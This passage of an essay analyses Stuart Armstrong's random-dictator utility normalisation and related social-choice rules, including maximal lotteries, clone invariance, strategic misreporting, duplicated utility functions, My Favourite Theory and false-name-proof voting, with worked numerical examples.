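If b and b′ were the only candidates, four of the six voters would rank b first, so b would get 2/3 and b′ would get 1/3. The clones share a probability of 1/2 in the full election, so b should get 1/3 and b′ should get 1/6. Random dictatorship instead gives b 1/6 and b′ 1/3, because it ignores how the three supporters of a rank the clones.

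Brandl and Brandt prove that only one rule satisfies both population-consistency and composition-consistency. It chooses maximal lotteries, which the mathematician Peter Fishburn proposed in 1984. Let M(x, y) be the number of voters who prefer x to y minus the number who prefer y to x. A lottery with probabilities q(x) is maximal if

Σ q(x) M(x, y) ≥ 0

for every candidate y. In other words, if we draw a candidate from the lottery and compare it with any fixed rival, the expected majority margin never favours the rival. A candidate who beats every other candidate head to head wins for certain. If b and b′ were the only candidates in the example, b would win outright, so in the full election the maximal lotteries are those that divide the probability between a and b in any way and give b′ nothing.

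The 2015 paper proved this result in a model that records only the share of the electorate with each ranking. The 2026 paper extends it to electorates with a finite number of voters. Its proof requires an unlimited number of possible candidates, and Brandl and Brandt describe exceptions when that number is fixed at four or more.

A maximal lottery can find some compromises that random dictatorship misses. If Carol joins Ann and Bob and likes B best, B beats A and C by two votes to one and wins for certain. But the rule uses only the voters' rankings, so B would also win if it were worth only 0.01 to Ann and Bob. We need utilities to tell a good compromise from a bad one.

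### From the lottery to a scale

Stuart Armstrong's 2019 post, *best utility normalisation method to date*, proposes using the random-dictator lottery to set scales. It presents this as an improvement on mean-max normalisation, which compares each function's best option with a random pick. It is often unclear what a random pick means. Suppose a computer carries out A if it outputs one letter, B if it outputs a certain pair of letters, and nothing otherwise. If it produces letters at random, it will carry out A more often than B, whether or not A is better. Similar difficulties arise when one option leads to twenty further choices and another leads to none, or when there are infinitely many options. A random pick can also give weight to options that none of the utility functions favour.

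In a 2018 comment on *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a reader had already suggested that anyone using the mean or the variance should draw the preferred policy of a random theory instead of drawing a policy uniformly.

Armstrong's method has four steps.

1. Find the favourite option x_i of each utility function.
2. Form the lottery that yields each x_j with probability p_j.
3. Set each scale to the utility of the function's favourite minus its expected utility from the lottery: s_i = U_i(x_i) − Σ p_j U_i(x_j).
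4. Choose the option with the highest Σ p_i U_i / s_i.

Because the weights sum to 1, we can also write the scale as

s_i = Σ p_j (U_i(x_i) − U_i(x_j)).

Each term is person i's loss if person j is drawn, multiplied by the probability of drawing j. In the framing of *Normalising utility as willingness to pay*, the total is the most that person i would pay to make the choice themselves rather than leave it to the lottery.

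In the running example, the favourites are A and B, and the lottery gives each a probability of 1/2. U1 is 1 at A and 0.5 on the lottery, so s_1 is 0.5. The same calculation gives s_2 = 0.5. A scores 0.5 × 1/0.5 = 1, B also scores 1, and C scores 0. If the clerk adds A′, U1's favourite can be either A or A′, and U2 is 0 at both, so the scales don't change and A still ties with B.

A reader of Armstrong's post worried that the method would neglect compromises, as random dictatorship does. Armstrong answered with an example of n utility functions, each with weight 1/n. Each function assigns 1 to its favourite option, 1/2 to a shared second choice, and 0 to everything else. The random-dictator lottery has expected utility 1/n under each function, so each function is divided by 1 − 1/n. A favourite therefore scores (1/n)/(1 − 1/n) = 1/(n − 1) in total. The compromise gets half of this from each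 of the n functions, for a total of n/(2(n − 1)). This is n/2 times a favourite's score, so the compromise ties when n = 2 and wins when n is larger.

In this method, the lottery only sets the scales. The sum then compares all the options, including those the lottery can never choose. But the example gives no reason to prefer this baseline to the others. Range normalisation also gives every function the same scale here, so the compromise has the same lead.

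### Using the outcome itself as the baseline

The 2018 commenter preferred a more ambitious method, which would divide each function by the difference in utility between its favourite outcome and the one the method chooses. This is circular, because the chosen outcome depends on the divisors. The commenter offered a proof that a consistent solution always exists and is unique, but withdrew the proposal after noticing a sign error. A function gains influence as its result improves, because its divisor shrinks, whereas the commenter had assumed it would lose influence.

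This is a problem in the running example because the method chooses whichever outcome we assume. If the outcome is A, the difference for U1 is zero, so U1 has unlimited influence and the method chooses A. If the outcome is B, the method chooses B by the same reasoning.

Random-dictator normalisation avoids this circularity because the lottery doesn't depend on what the method chooses. But a function with a large weight still gets a smaller scale, because the lottery often picks its best option. Its weight therefore counts twice. A commenter on Armstrong's post predicted that repeating the process with each result as the next baseline would make this double counting worse. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4 in the running example, the scales are 0.4 and 0.6, so the influences are 1.5 and 0.67, and the method chooses A. If A then becomes the baseline, U1's scale is zero and U2 has no influence.

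### Options that nobody would pick

Adding a cloned option, or any other option that is nobody's favourite, can't change the scales or how the existing options compare with each other. It can therefore change the choice only if the new option wins. This comes much closer to independence of irrelevant alternatives than any method based on the range or the average can.

It also solves the original form of Arrow's dreadful-option problem. Adding D, which is worth 0 to U1 and −3 to U2, leaves A and B tied because neither utility function ranks D first.

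The Pareto frontier gave the same result until we added a third function, with a weight of 0.001, that favoured D. U2's range then rose from 1 to 4. Under random-dictator normalisation, the third function gives D a probability of 0.001 in the lottery. U2's scale is about 0.504 and U1's is about 0.501, so A leads B by less than 1%. A strange theory with a tiny credence therefore barely affects the other theories' scales, unless the option it favours is so bad according to those theories that the probability times the loss is still large.

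The drawback is the same as for the frontier scale. If B is worth only 0.03 to U2, U2's scale falls to 0.015, and A and B still tie.

Armstrong also claims, correctly, that the method passes the test of irrelevant worlds. A function's favourite policy picks its favourite option in every world, so the function's scale over policies is the probability-weighted sum of its scales within the worlds. Splitting a world into two identical ones replaces one term of this sum with two that have the same total. In the earlier example, seeing a coin land changed the choice under variance normalisation. With this method the scales are 0.3 and 0.2 (if U1's favourite policy picks X in world 0, where U1 is indifferent), so the chooser picks B with or without the coin.

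### Two nearly equal favourites

The method is not always continuous in the data, although Armstrong's post says it is. Suppose we add an option E to the running example, with U2(E) = −3 and U1(E) almost equal to U1(A). The table shows what happens as U1(E) rises slightly.

| | E worth 0.99 to U1 | E worth 1.01 to U1 |
|---|---|---|
| U1's favourite | A | E |
| Lottery | A or B | E or B |
| s_1 | 0.5 | 0.505 |
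| s_2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Score of A | 1 | 0.99 |
| Score of B | 1 | 0.25 |
| Score of E | −2.01 | 0.25 |

A change of 0.02 in one utility quadruples U2's scale and raises the weight above which B beats A from 1/2 to about 2/3.

The jump happens because the method uses the value U2 assigns to U1's best option. When E overtakes A as U1's best option, U1's maximum barely changes, but U2 assigns very different values to A and E. Range and mean-max use only the value of each function's own best option, so they don't have this jump.

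Near-duplicates don't cause the same problem. If a slightly altered copy of A replaces A as the option with the highest utility under U1, the lottery contains the copy instead. But U2 assigns the two almost equal utility, so its scale hardly changes. The jump requires two options that are nearly equal under one function and far apart under another.

If U1 values both A and E at exactly 1, we have to decide which of them goes into the lottery. U2's scale is 0.5 if we use A and 2 if we use E. We could compromise by giving each tied favourite an equal chance, which makes the scale 1.25, but then the result depends on copies again. If the clerk copies A, two of the three tied favourites are A, and U2's scale falls to 1.

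Random serial dictatorship offers a better way to break ties. If U1 is drawn first, the choice narrows to A and E, and a second draw selects one of the other functions to break the tie. U2 is higher at A, so A is chosen and U2's scale is 0.5. Any options still tied after every function has been applied are clones, so it doesn't matter which one we take. This makes the method well defined and keeps it invariant to clones, but U2's scale still jumps as soon as U1 is higher at E than at A.

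### A crowd with no opinion

The treatment of ties also determines what happens when many functions are indifferent. A commenter on Armstrong's post raised the possibility that adding many copies of an indifferent utility function brings back mean-max normalisation. It does if an indifferent dictator picks uniformly from the list of options. As the number of copies grows, the lottery approaches a uniform random pick, and each function's scale approaches its best value minus its average.

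The commenter called this property desirable, but it also brings back the sensitivity to copies. Suppose U1 and U2 have weights of 0.05 each, and indifferent functions share the remaining 0.9. With only A, B and C, both scales are 0.65, and A and B tie. When the clerk adds A′, half the indifferent functions' weight goes to the two copies of A. U1's scale falls to 0.5 and U2's rises to 0.725, so A beats B by a factor of 1.45, compared with 1.5 under mean-max.

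Breaking ties by further draws works whether a function is completely indifferent or indifferent only at the top. In both cases the decision passes to U1 or U2, which have equal weights, so A and B tie however many copies there are, and the method never becomes mean-max. We could instead remove completely indifferent functions before forming the lottery, since they can't affect the final sum, but that would fix only the first case. If most of the weight belongs to people who want only to avoid C, they are indifferent between A and B, and their uniform picks would still depend on how often the list contains A.

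### When the scale is zero

A function's scale is zero if the lottery always yields one of its best options. Armstrong says the method must then choose one of the function's best options, and can use the other functions to decide between them. He points out that this leaves a fairly large set to choose from, because it includes every other function's best option.

Two functions with zero scales can't conflict either, because the first function's favourite option must also be best for the second.

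But the large set may exclude every compromise. Suppose A is best under U1 and B is best under U2, as before, and both functions give a new option, M, a value of 0.9. A third function, with a weight of 0.001, gives A and B a value of 1 and M a value of 0.999. The lottery always yields A or B, so the third function's scale is zero. The method must then choose A or B, even though the third function has almost no weight and rates M only slightly lower. Without that function, M would win by about 1.8 to 1.

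This violates continuity in weights, because the third function has a veto at every positive weight and no influence at zero. Ignoring functions with a zero scale instead would be just as bad if M were a disaster for the third function. The lottery yields only the third function's best options, so it provides no information about how much worse the others are.

### Lying about one's favourite

Armstrong warns against confusing random dictatorship with a normalisation based on it, since only the rule itself is immune to lying. The jump in the table shows how a lie can succeed. Suppose U1 belongs to Ann, who values E at 0.99. A and B tie if she tells the truth, but A wins by a wide margin if she says 1.01. She risks little, because E scores far below A and won't be chosen.

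A commenter on Armstrong's post described the general strategy, in which people might sacrifice a little of their own utility by submitting a lottery option that is terrible for others. This increases the others' scales and reduces their influence. The person behind U2 can do the same by naming an option that is nearly as good for him as B and worth −3 to Ann. Both scales then rise to about 2 and the tie returns. When everyone does this, the result depends on who can find the worst option for the other side.

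The same commenter suggested that two people could cooperate by submitting the same option. Suppose two people, with weights of 0.28 each, have different favourites worth 1 to them but share a second choice, M, worth 0.9 to both. A third person, with a weight of 0.44, cares only about N. Everything else is worth 0. If everyone submits their true favourite, M scores 0.70 and N scores 0.79, so N wins. If the first two people both submit M, the lottery becomes much better for them, which lowers their scales from 0.72 to about 0.50. M then scores 1.02 and N still scores 0.79, so M wins.

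These examples don't show that another normalisation would be safe. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* reports that every non-dictatorial normalisation that picks Pareto outcomes sometimes rewards lying. The normalisation here is unusual because a small lie about one option can have such a large effect on someone else's scale. This is a serious problem for a committee whose members know each other's preferences, but not for a single chooser who weighs several theories and has no reason to deceive herself.

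### Which axiom fails

Dhillon and Mertens proved that only range normalisation satisfies all their axioms, so this method must violate at least one of them. It satisfies anonymity, because swapping two people with equal weights doesn't change the lottery. It also satisfies independence of redundant alternatives when everyone has a single favourite among the other options. A redundant option is equivalent to a lottery over those options, so nobody can strictly prefer it to her favourite. Someone can value the two equally only if that lottery always yields her favourite, which makes the redundant option a clone of her favourite.

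Monotonicity fails, at least in Brandl's version. To see this, take the running example with D on the list, and add Carol, who is indifferent between all the options. Each person has a weight of 1/3.

| Option | U1 | U2 | Carol at first | Carol later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | −3 | 0 | 1 |

At first A and B tie, provided that the choice passes to the other two when Carol is drawn. Carol then starts to prefer B slightly to A, so by monotonicity B should win. But her new favourite is D, which now has a probability of 1/3 in the lottery. U1's scale becomes 2/3 and U2's becomes 5/3, so A scores 0.5 and B about 0.25, which means Carol's preference for B over A has helped A.

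The same example shows that the method violates Börgers and Choo's separability condition, since Carol changes the rate at which the method trades U1 against U2. The method may also violate Dhillon and Mertens's continuity axiom, but the jump between A and E doesn't prove this, because their definition of continuity is weaker than the one used here.

How much this matters depends on whether Carol should be able to affect the comparison. A defender of the method could say that D is now a real possibility, so its low utility under U2 has become relevant. That would explain why U2's scale should change, but it is hard to see why U2 should lose influence because a third person wants an option to which U2 assigns very low utility.

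### Learning how large the universe is

The computer engineer Wei Dai raised a different objection in reply to Armstrong's post. Suppose a chooser sets the scales while she is unsure how large the universe is. When she later learns more about its size, she may put nearly all her effort into total utilitarianism if the universe is larger than she expected, and almost none if it is smaller.

Suppose an agent has equal credence in total utilitarianism and in a theory that cares only about keeping promises. There is a 1% chance that the universe is large. She can save a million lives if it is large and one life if it is small, but either way she would have to break a promise. She will learn the size before she acts.

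The expected number of lives at stake is 0.01 × 1,000,000 + 0.99 × 1, or about 10,000. Random dictatorship would save them half the time, so total utilitarianism has a scale of about 5,000. Keeping the promise is worth 1 on the other theory, whose scale is 0.5. Keeping the promise scores 1 whatever the size of the universe, while saving the lives at stake scores 100 if the universe turns out to be large and 0.0001 if it turns out to be small. The relative influence of the two theories therefore differs by a factor of a million between the two cases, even though her credences in them are the same.

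One could defend this result as a good bargain. If she saves the lives in a large universe and keeps the promise in a small one, she achieves 99.99% of the expected value available on total utilitarianism and 99% of that available on the other theory. Random dictatorship would achieve only half on each, so before she learns the size, the arrangement is better according to both theories. But someone who already knows the universe is small may see no reason to honour a bargain she never made, and the method doesn't determine which earlier state of ignorance should set her scales. Range and mean-max normalisation face the same difficulty, since they give the same ratio between the two scales in this example.

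Armstrong replied that one could set the scales separately for each possible size. Total utilitarianism would then have a scale of 500,000 in a large universe and 0.5 in a small one. The two theories would have equal influence whichever size she discovered.

He saw a problem with this himself. If we divide a utility function by different numbers in different circumstances, the expected value of the result is no longer a rescaled version of the original expected value. Suppose that, before learning the universe's size, she must also choose between a plan that saves a million lives but works only in a large universe and a plan that saves one life but works only in a small one. The promise theory is indifferent between them. The first plan saves 10,000 lives in expectation, and the second saves 0.99. With separate scales, the first is worth 0.01 × 1,000,000/500,000 = 0.02 on total utilitarianism,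 and the second is worth 0.99 × 1/0.5 = 1.98. She would choose the second plan, although it is far worse on one theory and no better on the other. Armstrong asked whether there was an obvious improvement, but the discussion ended without one.

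## When utility functions are duplicated

Copying an option leaves the random-dictator scales alone. But every utility function has a share in the lottery, so copying a utility function can change all the scales. (As before, worked numbers that come with no source are the text's own.)

### Why a large weight counts twice

Write L_ij for what function i loses if the lottery draws function j as dictator. Since L_ii is zero, i's scale is

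s_i = Σ_{j≠i} p_j L_ij.

The weights in this sum add up to 1 − p_i. Let L̄_i be i's average loss under the other dictators, weighted by their probabilities. Then s_i = (1 − p_i)L̄_i, and i's influence on the final sum is

p_i / s_i = [p_i / (1 − p_i)] / L̄_i.

The fraction p_i/(1 − p_i) is the odds that the lottery draws i, but we wanted i's weight in that place. For small weights the difference is negligible, since a weight of 0.01 has odds of about 0.0101. But weights of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99 have odds of 1, 9 and 99.

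Armstrong raises the problem in *best utility normalisation method to date*, using weights of 9/10 and 1/10. In the running example, U1 wants only A and U2 wants only B. If U1 has the larger weight, the lottery yields A with probability 0.9, so s_1 is 0.1 and s_2 is 0.9. The influences are 0.9/0.1 = 9 and 0.1/0.9 = 1/9, a ratio of 81 to 1, while the ratio of weights is only 9 to 1. When two functions are fully opposed, their odds are inverses of each other, so the ratio of influences is always the square of the ratio of weights.

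This can change the choice when a compromise option is available. Suppose option M is worth 0.95 to both functions. Under range normalisation, A scores 0.9 and M scores 0.95, so M wins. Under random-dictator normalisation, A scores 9 and M scores 0.95 × (9 + 1/9), or about 8.66, so A wins. Random-dictator normalisation would choose M only if M were worth more than 81/82, or about 0.988, to both functions.

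One could defend the extra influence by treating the lottery as a fallback. Someone who does well without an agreement can hold out for more, and in the lottery the person behind U1 would get her way nine times in ten. But that only explains why her weight should matter through the fallback, not why we should multiply by it again when we take the sum. Armstrong wasn't sure how serious the problem was. Since the weights come out squared, taking a square root is an obvious remedy, but he noted that it causes problems with continuity.

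### Copies and near-copies

Suppose we list U1 m times and U2 once, each with weight 1/(m + 1). Each copy of U1 loses only when U2 dictates, so its scale is 1/(m + 1) and its influence is 1. U2 loses whenever any of the m copies dictates, so its scale is m/(m + 1) and its influence is 1/m. Together, the copies have an influence of m, compared with 1/m for U2, a ratio of m² to 1.

Each copy's influence stays the same as m grows, so the copies' total influence rises to m. The other factor of m comes from U2, which loses influence because every extra copy makes the lottery worse for U2.

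The functions don't have to agree exactly. Armstrong's post also describes ten equally weighted functions, nine of which roughly agree while the tenth is completely different. Suppose each function values its own favourite at 1, and each of the nine has a different favourite and values those of the other eight at 1 − d, where d is small. The tenth function's favourite is worth 0 to the nine, and theirs are worth 0 to it. Each of the nine then loses d when another of the nine dictates, and has a scale of 0.1 + 0.8d. The tenth has a scale of 0.9.

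| Value of the nine's favourites to each other | Combined influence of the nine against the tenth | Under range normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
| 0.99 | 75 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
| 0.9 | 45 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 16.2 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
| 0 | 9 to 1 | 9 to 1 |

So deleting exact copies before forming the lottery would barely help. It would reduce the ratio in the top row to 1 to 1 but leave the next row at 75 to 1.

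A collective normalisation can avoid this squaring. The scale that Gonczarowski and Segev propose also depends on everyone's preferences, but only through the Pareto frontier. A copy of U1 prefers one lottery to another exactly when U1 does, so adding one doesn't change which lotteries are on the frontier. The scales stay the same, and m copies count m times as much as one. The squaring therefore comes from putting the weights into the baseline, not from letting one function's scale depend on the others.

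### Splitting a function and adding one

Splitting a utility function's weight among copies of it gives it no extra influence. If we replace U1, which has a weight of 0.9, with nine copies weighted 0.1 each, the lottery still yields A with probability 0.9, so each copy keeps U1's scale of 0.1. Each copy has an influence of 1, and their total is still 9. U2's scale doesn't change either. Random-dictator normalisation therefore satisfies splitting invariance.

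This is consistent with the odds formula, even though each copy's weight of 0.1 has odds of 1/9 and the odds of the nine copies add up to only 1. A copy loses nothing when another copy dictates, so its average loss over the other nine functions on the list is 1/9 instead of 1, which exactly makes up for the lower odds.

Adding a copy of a utility function with the same weight as the others changes the result under any method whose result depends on the weights. An individual normalisation gives every copy the same scale regardless of the other functions on the list, so m copies count m to 1 against one opponent with an equally large scale. With the random-dictator scale, they count m² to 1.

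Range normalisation is therefore also sensitive to added copies, as is any method that gives two people more weight than one. Armstrong's method differs in how much the result changes.

Copying everyone equally is a form of splitting, because every set of preferences keeps its share of the total weight. The homogeneity condition of Brandl and Brandt requires a method to ignore such copying. A method can meet this condition and still give m copies of a utility function m² times the weight of a single one, so meeting it is little evidence of adding.

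### Two people who agree

Suppose Ann and Bob have the utilities U1 and U2, and Carol joins them with the same preferences as Ann. Carol is a separate person with her own stake in the result, so in a group, two people who agree should count as two. A method that ignored Carol because Ann already favoured A would treat preferences as what matters and people as a way of finding out about them.

On this view, a normalisation should give m people who agree m times the total influence of one equally weighted opponent. The range and the other individual normalisations do this in the running example. The random-dictator scale instead gives Ann and Carol an influence of 1 each and Bob an influence of 1/2, so Ann and Carol each count for twice as much as Bob. With a hundred people on one side and Bob on the other, each of the hundred would count for a hundred times as much as Bob.

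To show the effect, let M be a modest compromise worth 0.75 to each of the three people. If everyone counts equally, M beats A by 2.25 to 2. Under the random-dictator scale, A still scores 2 but M scores only 0.75 × 2.5 = 1.875, so A wins. Bob gets nothing, although M would have given him 0.75 and left the other two only 0.25 worse off each.

Majority rule is harsher still, since it would also choose A over M and would do so regardless of how much anyone stood to gain or lose. But people usually adopt a weighted sum because they want a minority's stakes to count. If they wanted to favour majorities, they could do so openly by changing the weights.

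### One moral theory or several

Moral theories are harder to count than people. Prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off, has a different version for every answer to how much more they matter, so a chooser could list it as one theory or as a hundred.

My Favourite Theory is the rule of following whichever theory has the most credence, and splitting one theory into several entries can greatly change what a chooser should do under it. Suppose she has 10% credence in utilitarianism and divides the other 90% equally between ten versions of prioritarianism. If the versions count as separate theories, each has only 9%, so utilitarianism is her favourite. Under this rule, she should follow it even when all ten versions recommend the opposite.

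Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defended the rule in 2014, proposed that two theories are versions of the same one if and only if the chooser is certain that she will never face a situation in which they prescribe different things. The philosopher William MacAskill objected with a case like the one above. The ten versions might some day prescribe different things, so this test counts them as separate theories, and the rule requires her to follow utilitarianism now.

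Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, replies that the objection must rest on one of two ideas. One is that a person should do whatever is most likely to be right, but that rule can lead her through a cycle of choices that leaves her with less value than she started with. The other is that the versions of prioritarianism obviously belong together. In that case, there is a non-arbitrary way of grouping theories, and My Favourite Theory could use it. He adds that My Favourite Theory may be biased against theories that contain an arbitrary element, such as an exact degree of priority, but that the bias may be justified because arbitrariness is a defect in a theory.

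The dilemma is a good defence of My Favourite Theory, but the remark about arbitrariness is weaker. If being arbitrary makes a theory less plausible, her credence in it should already be lower, and the rule would then penalise it a second time.

A weighted sum mostly avoids the dispute. Under any individual normalisation, ten versions that agree about the options at hand contribute their full 90% between them, whether we list them together or separately. So this view of copies requires both splitting invariance and influence proportional to the combined credence. Random-dictator normalisation satisfies splitting invariance, because the number of versions makes no difference to it, but it violates proportional influence. If utilitarianism and prioritarianism are fully opposed, the side with 90% credence outweighs the other by 81 to 1.

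Splitting invariance helps only if the chooser divides a theory's credence among its versions. If she spreads her credence evenly over every theory she can name, naming another version adds a copy of the theory without reducing the credence of each existing version relative to its rivals. Three versions against one rival would then count 3 to 1 under an individual normalisation and 9 to 1 under the random-dictator scale. No normalisation can correct credences set by counting named theories, but the random-dictator scale makes the error worse by squaring the ratio.

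### Merging theories before scaling them

Versions of a theory usually disagree about something, so we have to decide whether to combine them before setting the scale. Gustafsson describes a variant of My Favourite Theory, due to Christian Tarsney, in which we add theories together wherever their content lets us compare their units, and then follow the most plausible of the resulting groups. Similarly, we could normalise each group instead of each theory.

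The result can depend on whether we scale utility functions separately or first combine those that belong to the same theory. Suppose three utility functions over options A, B and C each have a weight of 1/3: U1 = (1, 0, 0), U2 = (0, 1, 0) and U3 = (0, 0, 1). If we scale them separately, the three options tie. If U1 and U2 are instead versions of one theory and share a unit, we first average them to get (0.5, 0.5, 0). Range normalisation stretches this to (1, 1, 0), with a weight of 2/3, so A and B score 2/3 each and C scores 1/3. Under the random-dictator scale, the merged theory outweighs U3 by 4 to 1.

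The result changes because normalising stretches the average. U1 and U2 disagree about A and B, so averaging them halves their best values, and normalising the average undoes this. The commenter on Armstrong's post hoped for invariance under partitioning, meaning that the result would stay the same however we grouped the functions. This is a much stronger condition than splitting invariance, which covers only groups of identical functions, and range normalisation fails it too.

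Someone who thinks the versions share a real unit has a reason to keep that unit within the group. But she then needs to know which utility functions belong to each group, so she again faces the problem of telling theories apart.

Gustafsson has since rejected My Favourite Theory for a reason unrelated to counting theories. Suppose a chooser has credence 0.5 in each of two theories and is about to hear an argument that will raise her credence in one of them to 0.6. Whichever theory it favours, she will then choose between an option worth 5 on that theory and 1 on the other, and an option worth 4 on both. Under My Favourite Theory, she takes the first option in either case. Whichever theory is true, the argument has a 0.6 chance of favouring it, so this plan has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 on that theory. Always taking the second option would give 4, so My Favourite Theory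 commits her to a plan that is worse according to both theories.

He argues that variance normalisation and other approaches that avoid comparing value across theories have the same problem. A range that is reset at each choice shows why. The range is 1 on the theory she now favours and 3 on the other, so scaling makes the two disagreements equally large, and she follows the theory she now favours because she has higher credence in it. Using a single scale for both choices avoids this here, because each theory's range averages 2. A method can therefore treat copies correctly and still fail if it resets its scales at every step.

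### Voters who may not exist

Ten identical votes in an anonymous online poll might come from ten people or from one person with ten accounts. In *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation*, Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2025) describe a voter who keeps refreshing a web page and selecting the same option.

A voting rule is false-name-proof if nobody benefits from casting more than one vote. It satisfies participation if nobody benefits from not voting. Bonifacio and Fioravanti show that together these requirements make the number of identical votes irrelevant. Suppose Ann votes once, then casts an identical second vote. By false-name-proofness, the result with one vote is at least as good for her as the result with two. Now suppose the second vote came from someone else with the same preferences. By participation, the result with two votes is at least as good for that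 person, and therefore for Ann, as the result with one. In their model nobody is indifferent between two options, so the results must be the same.

So a hundred votes for A and one for B must give the same result as one vote for each. If the rule also treats options alike, it can't pick a winner. Bonifacio and Fioravanti prove that no rule without lotteries can meet all three requirements when voters may rank the options in any order.

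*Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules* (Conitzer, 2008) identifies every randomised voting rule that satisfies a stronger version of false-name-proofness, in which a voter's extra votes may differ from their first. Each such rule picks an option at random with some fixed probability. Otherwise, it draws two options at random. If every voter prefers the same one, that option wins, and if not, the rule tosses a fair coin to choose between them.

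The drawback is that even a vote of 100 to 1 ends in a coin toss, as Wagman and Conitzer (2008) point out in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*. In a large electorate somebody will nearly always disagree, so the votes have almost no effect on the result.

They show that a small cost for each extra vote changes this when there are two options. If a voter's favourite is worth 1 and the other option 0, and each vote after the first costs c, an extra vote is worth casting only if it raises the favourite's chance of winning by more than c. The most responsive safe rule gives the leading option a probability of 1/2 plus c times its lead, up to a maximum of 1, and chooses a unanimous favourite for certain. With c = 0.15, an option leading by 4 votes to 3 has a 65% chance of winning, and one leading by four votes is certain to win. As the electorate grows, close results become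 rare, and the probability that the rule picks the majority's favourite approaches 1.

That result assumes people cheat alone. If supporters of an option can share the cost of extra votes, the rule has to respond much more weakly to a lead. With c = 0.1 and between a third and two thirds of people on each side, the best rule of this kind goes against the majority at least 40% of the time in very large electorates.

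To guard against false names, a normalisation must give m copies of U1 the same total influence as one. The range allows a ratio of m to 1 and the random-dictator scale allows m² to 1, so the random-dictator scale rewards someone with spare accounts even more. A method that uses utilities can look for a compromise instead of tossing a coin, but ignoring how many people hold each preference can still cause large losses. Suppose a hundred real people want only A, one wants only B, and M is worth 0.6 to everyone. If the two sides have equal influence, M beats A by 1.2 to 1, and a hundred people lose 0.4 each so that one can gain 0.6.

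Ignoring exact copies wouldn't stop the cheating, because someone with ten accounts could change a number slightly in each report and the method would count all ten. To prevent this, the method would have to discount similar reports too, including those of honest people who happen to agree.

Another approach is to check who sent the reports. In *Limited Verification of Identities to Induce False-Name-Proofness*, Conitzer (2007) studies protocols that check whether the reports in certain groups all came from different people, and discard some of them if they didn't. He works out when these limited checks remove any reason to use several names, with majority voting as one example. When they do, each remaining report can count as one person's, so m people who agree can again have m times the influence of one.

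## Square roots and other repairs

Armstrong's tentative remedy for the squared weights, in *best utility normalisation method to date*, is to use √p_i in place of p_i. He expects trouble with continuity either as a weight approaches zero or as two utility functions become identical. He doesn't work out the details, and they depend on where the square root goes, because the method uses the weights twice, in the lottery and again in the final sum. (Worked numbers that come with no source are again the text's own.)

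### One square root or two

In the running example, U1 and U2 have weights of 0.9 and 0.1. Their square roots are about 0.949 and 0.316, a ratio of 3 to 1, so a lottery based on them draws U1 with probability 0.75 and U2 with probability 0.25. The scales are then 0.25 for U1 and 0.75 for U2. If the final sum also uses the square roots, U1 gains a factor of 3 from the scales and another from the sum, so the influences are in the ratio 9 to 1, which matches the weights.

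Taking the square root in only one place gives a ratio of 27 to 1. If we use it only in the lottery, the scales differ by a factor of 3 and the weights in the sum by a factor of 9. If we use it only in the sum, the scales differ by a factor of 9 and the weights by a factor of 3.

With two opposed functions, taking the square roots of both weights gives the right ratio at any weights, but this doesn't always work with three. Suppose three functions have weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and each values a different option at 1 and everything else at 0. The first should have twice the influence of either of the others. The square roots of the weights are 0.707, 0.5 and 0.5, so the lottery draws the functions with probabilities of 0.414, 0.293 and 0.293. The corresponding odds are 0.707, 0.414 and 0.414, which gives a ratio of 1.71 to 1, compared with 3 to 1 without the square roots.

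The shortfall can change which option is chosen. Suppose an option M is worth 0.9 to each of the two smaller functions and 0 to the first. The first function's favourite beats M by 2 to 1.8 when the ratio is 2 to 1, but loses by 1.8 to 1.71 when the ratio is 1.71 to 1.

The shortfall grows with the number of functions. Double counting happens because the odds exceed the weight. When the weights are small, the two are almost equal and little needs repair, but the square root still has its full effect. If one function has a weight of 0.04 and 96 others have 0.01 each, all with different favourites, the first should have four times the influence of any other. The random-dictator scale gives it 4.13 times as much, and the version with square roots gives it 2.02 times.

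### Listing one function nine times

If we split U1, which has weight 0.9, into nine copies with weight 0.1 each, all ten entries have the same weight and therefore the same square root. The lottery then draws each entry with probability 0.1, and the ratio returns to 81 to 1.

In general, m equal copies of U1 have a combined square-root weight √m times that of a single copy, and the ratio of influences is 9m to 1. With 900 copies, the ratio is 8,100 to 1. The other side can do the same. If U1 is listed once, listing U2 nine times brings the ratio down to 1 to 1.

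Even with a fixed number of copies, the result depends on how the weight is split between them. Two copies of U1 with weights of 0.8 and 0.1 outweigh U2 by 14.7 to 1. With weights of 0.45 each, the ratio is 18 to 1.

We could add up the weights of identical functions before taking the square root. This restores the 9 to 1 ratio for exact copies but does nothing for near-copies. In the earlier example of nine similar functions that value each other's favourites at 1 − d, the ratio approaches 81 to 1 as d shrinks, then falls to 9 to 1 when d reaches zero and we merge them. This is presumably the problem Armstrong had in mind when he mentioned utility functions becoming identical. Never merging identical functions avoids this jump, but then the result depends on how we list the functions.

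### Only a linear change survives splitting

Perhaps some other transformation would do better than the square root. Suppose we replace every weight p with g(p), where g is positive for positive weights. Let U1 and U2 be fully opposed, with weights p and 1 − p. If we use g in both the lottery and the sum, the ratio of their influences is

[g(p) / g(1 − p)]².

Now list U1 as two copies with weights a and b, where a + b = p. Each copy loses only when U2 dictates, so the ratio becomes

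[(g(a) + g(b)) / g(1 − p)]².

Splitting invariance requires the two ratios to be equal, so

g(a + b) = g(a) + g(b)

whenever a + b is less than 1. Using g only in the lottery or only in the sum leads to the same equation, because splitting then changes just one of the two factors.

This is Cauchy's functional equation. Applying it repeatedly gives g(kx) = k g(x) for any whole number k, as long as kx is below 1. Let c = 2g(1/2), and take any fraction a/b below 1, where a and b are whole numbers. Since 1/2 is b times 1/(2b), g(1/(2b)) = g(1/2)/b = c/(2b). Since a/b is 2a times 1/(2b), g(a/b) = 2a × c/(2b) = c × a/b. Because g is positive, adding to a weight can only increase g, so for an irrational weight p, g(p) lies between the values of g at fractions just below and just above p. Those values can be made as close to cp as we like, so g(p) = cp for every weight below 1.

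But multiplying every weight by c doesn't change the choice, so any transformation whose result is unaffected by splitting leaves the ratio at 81 to 1.

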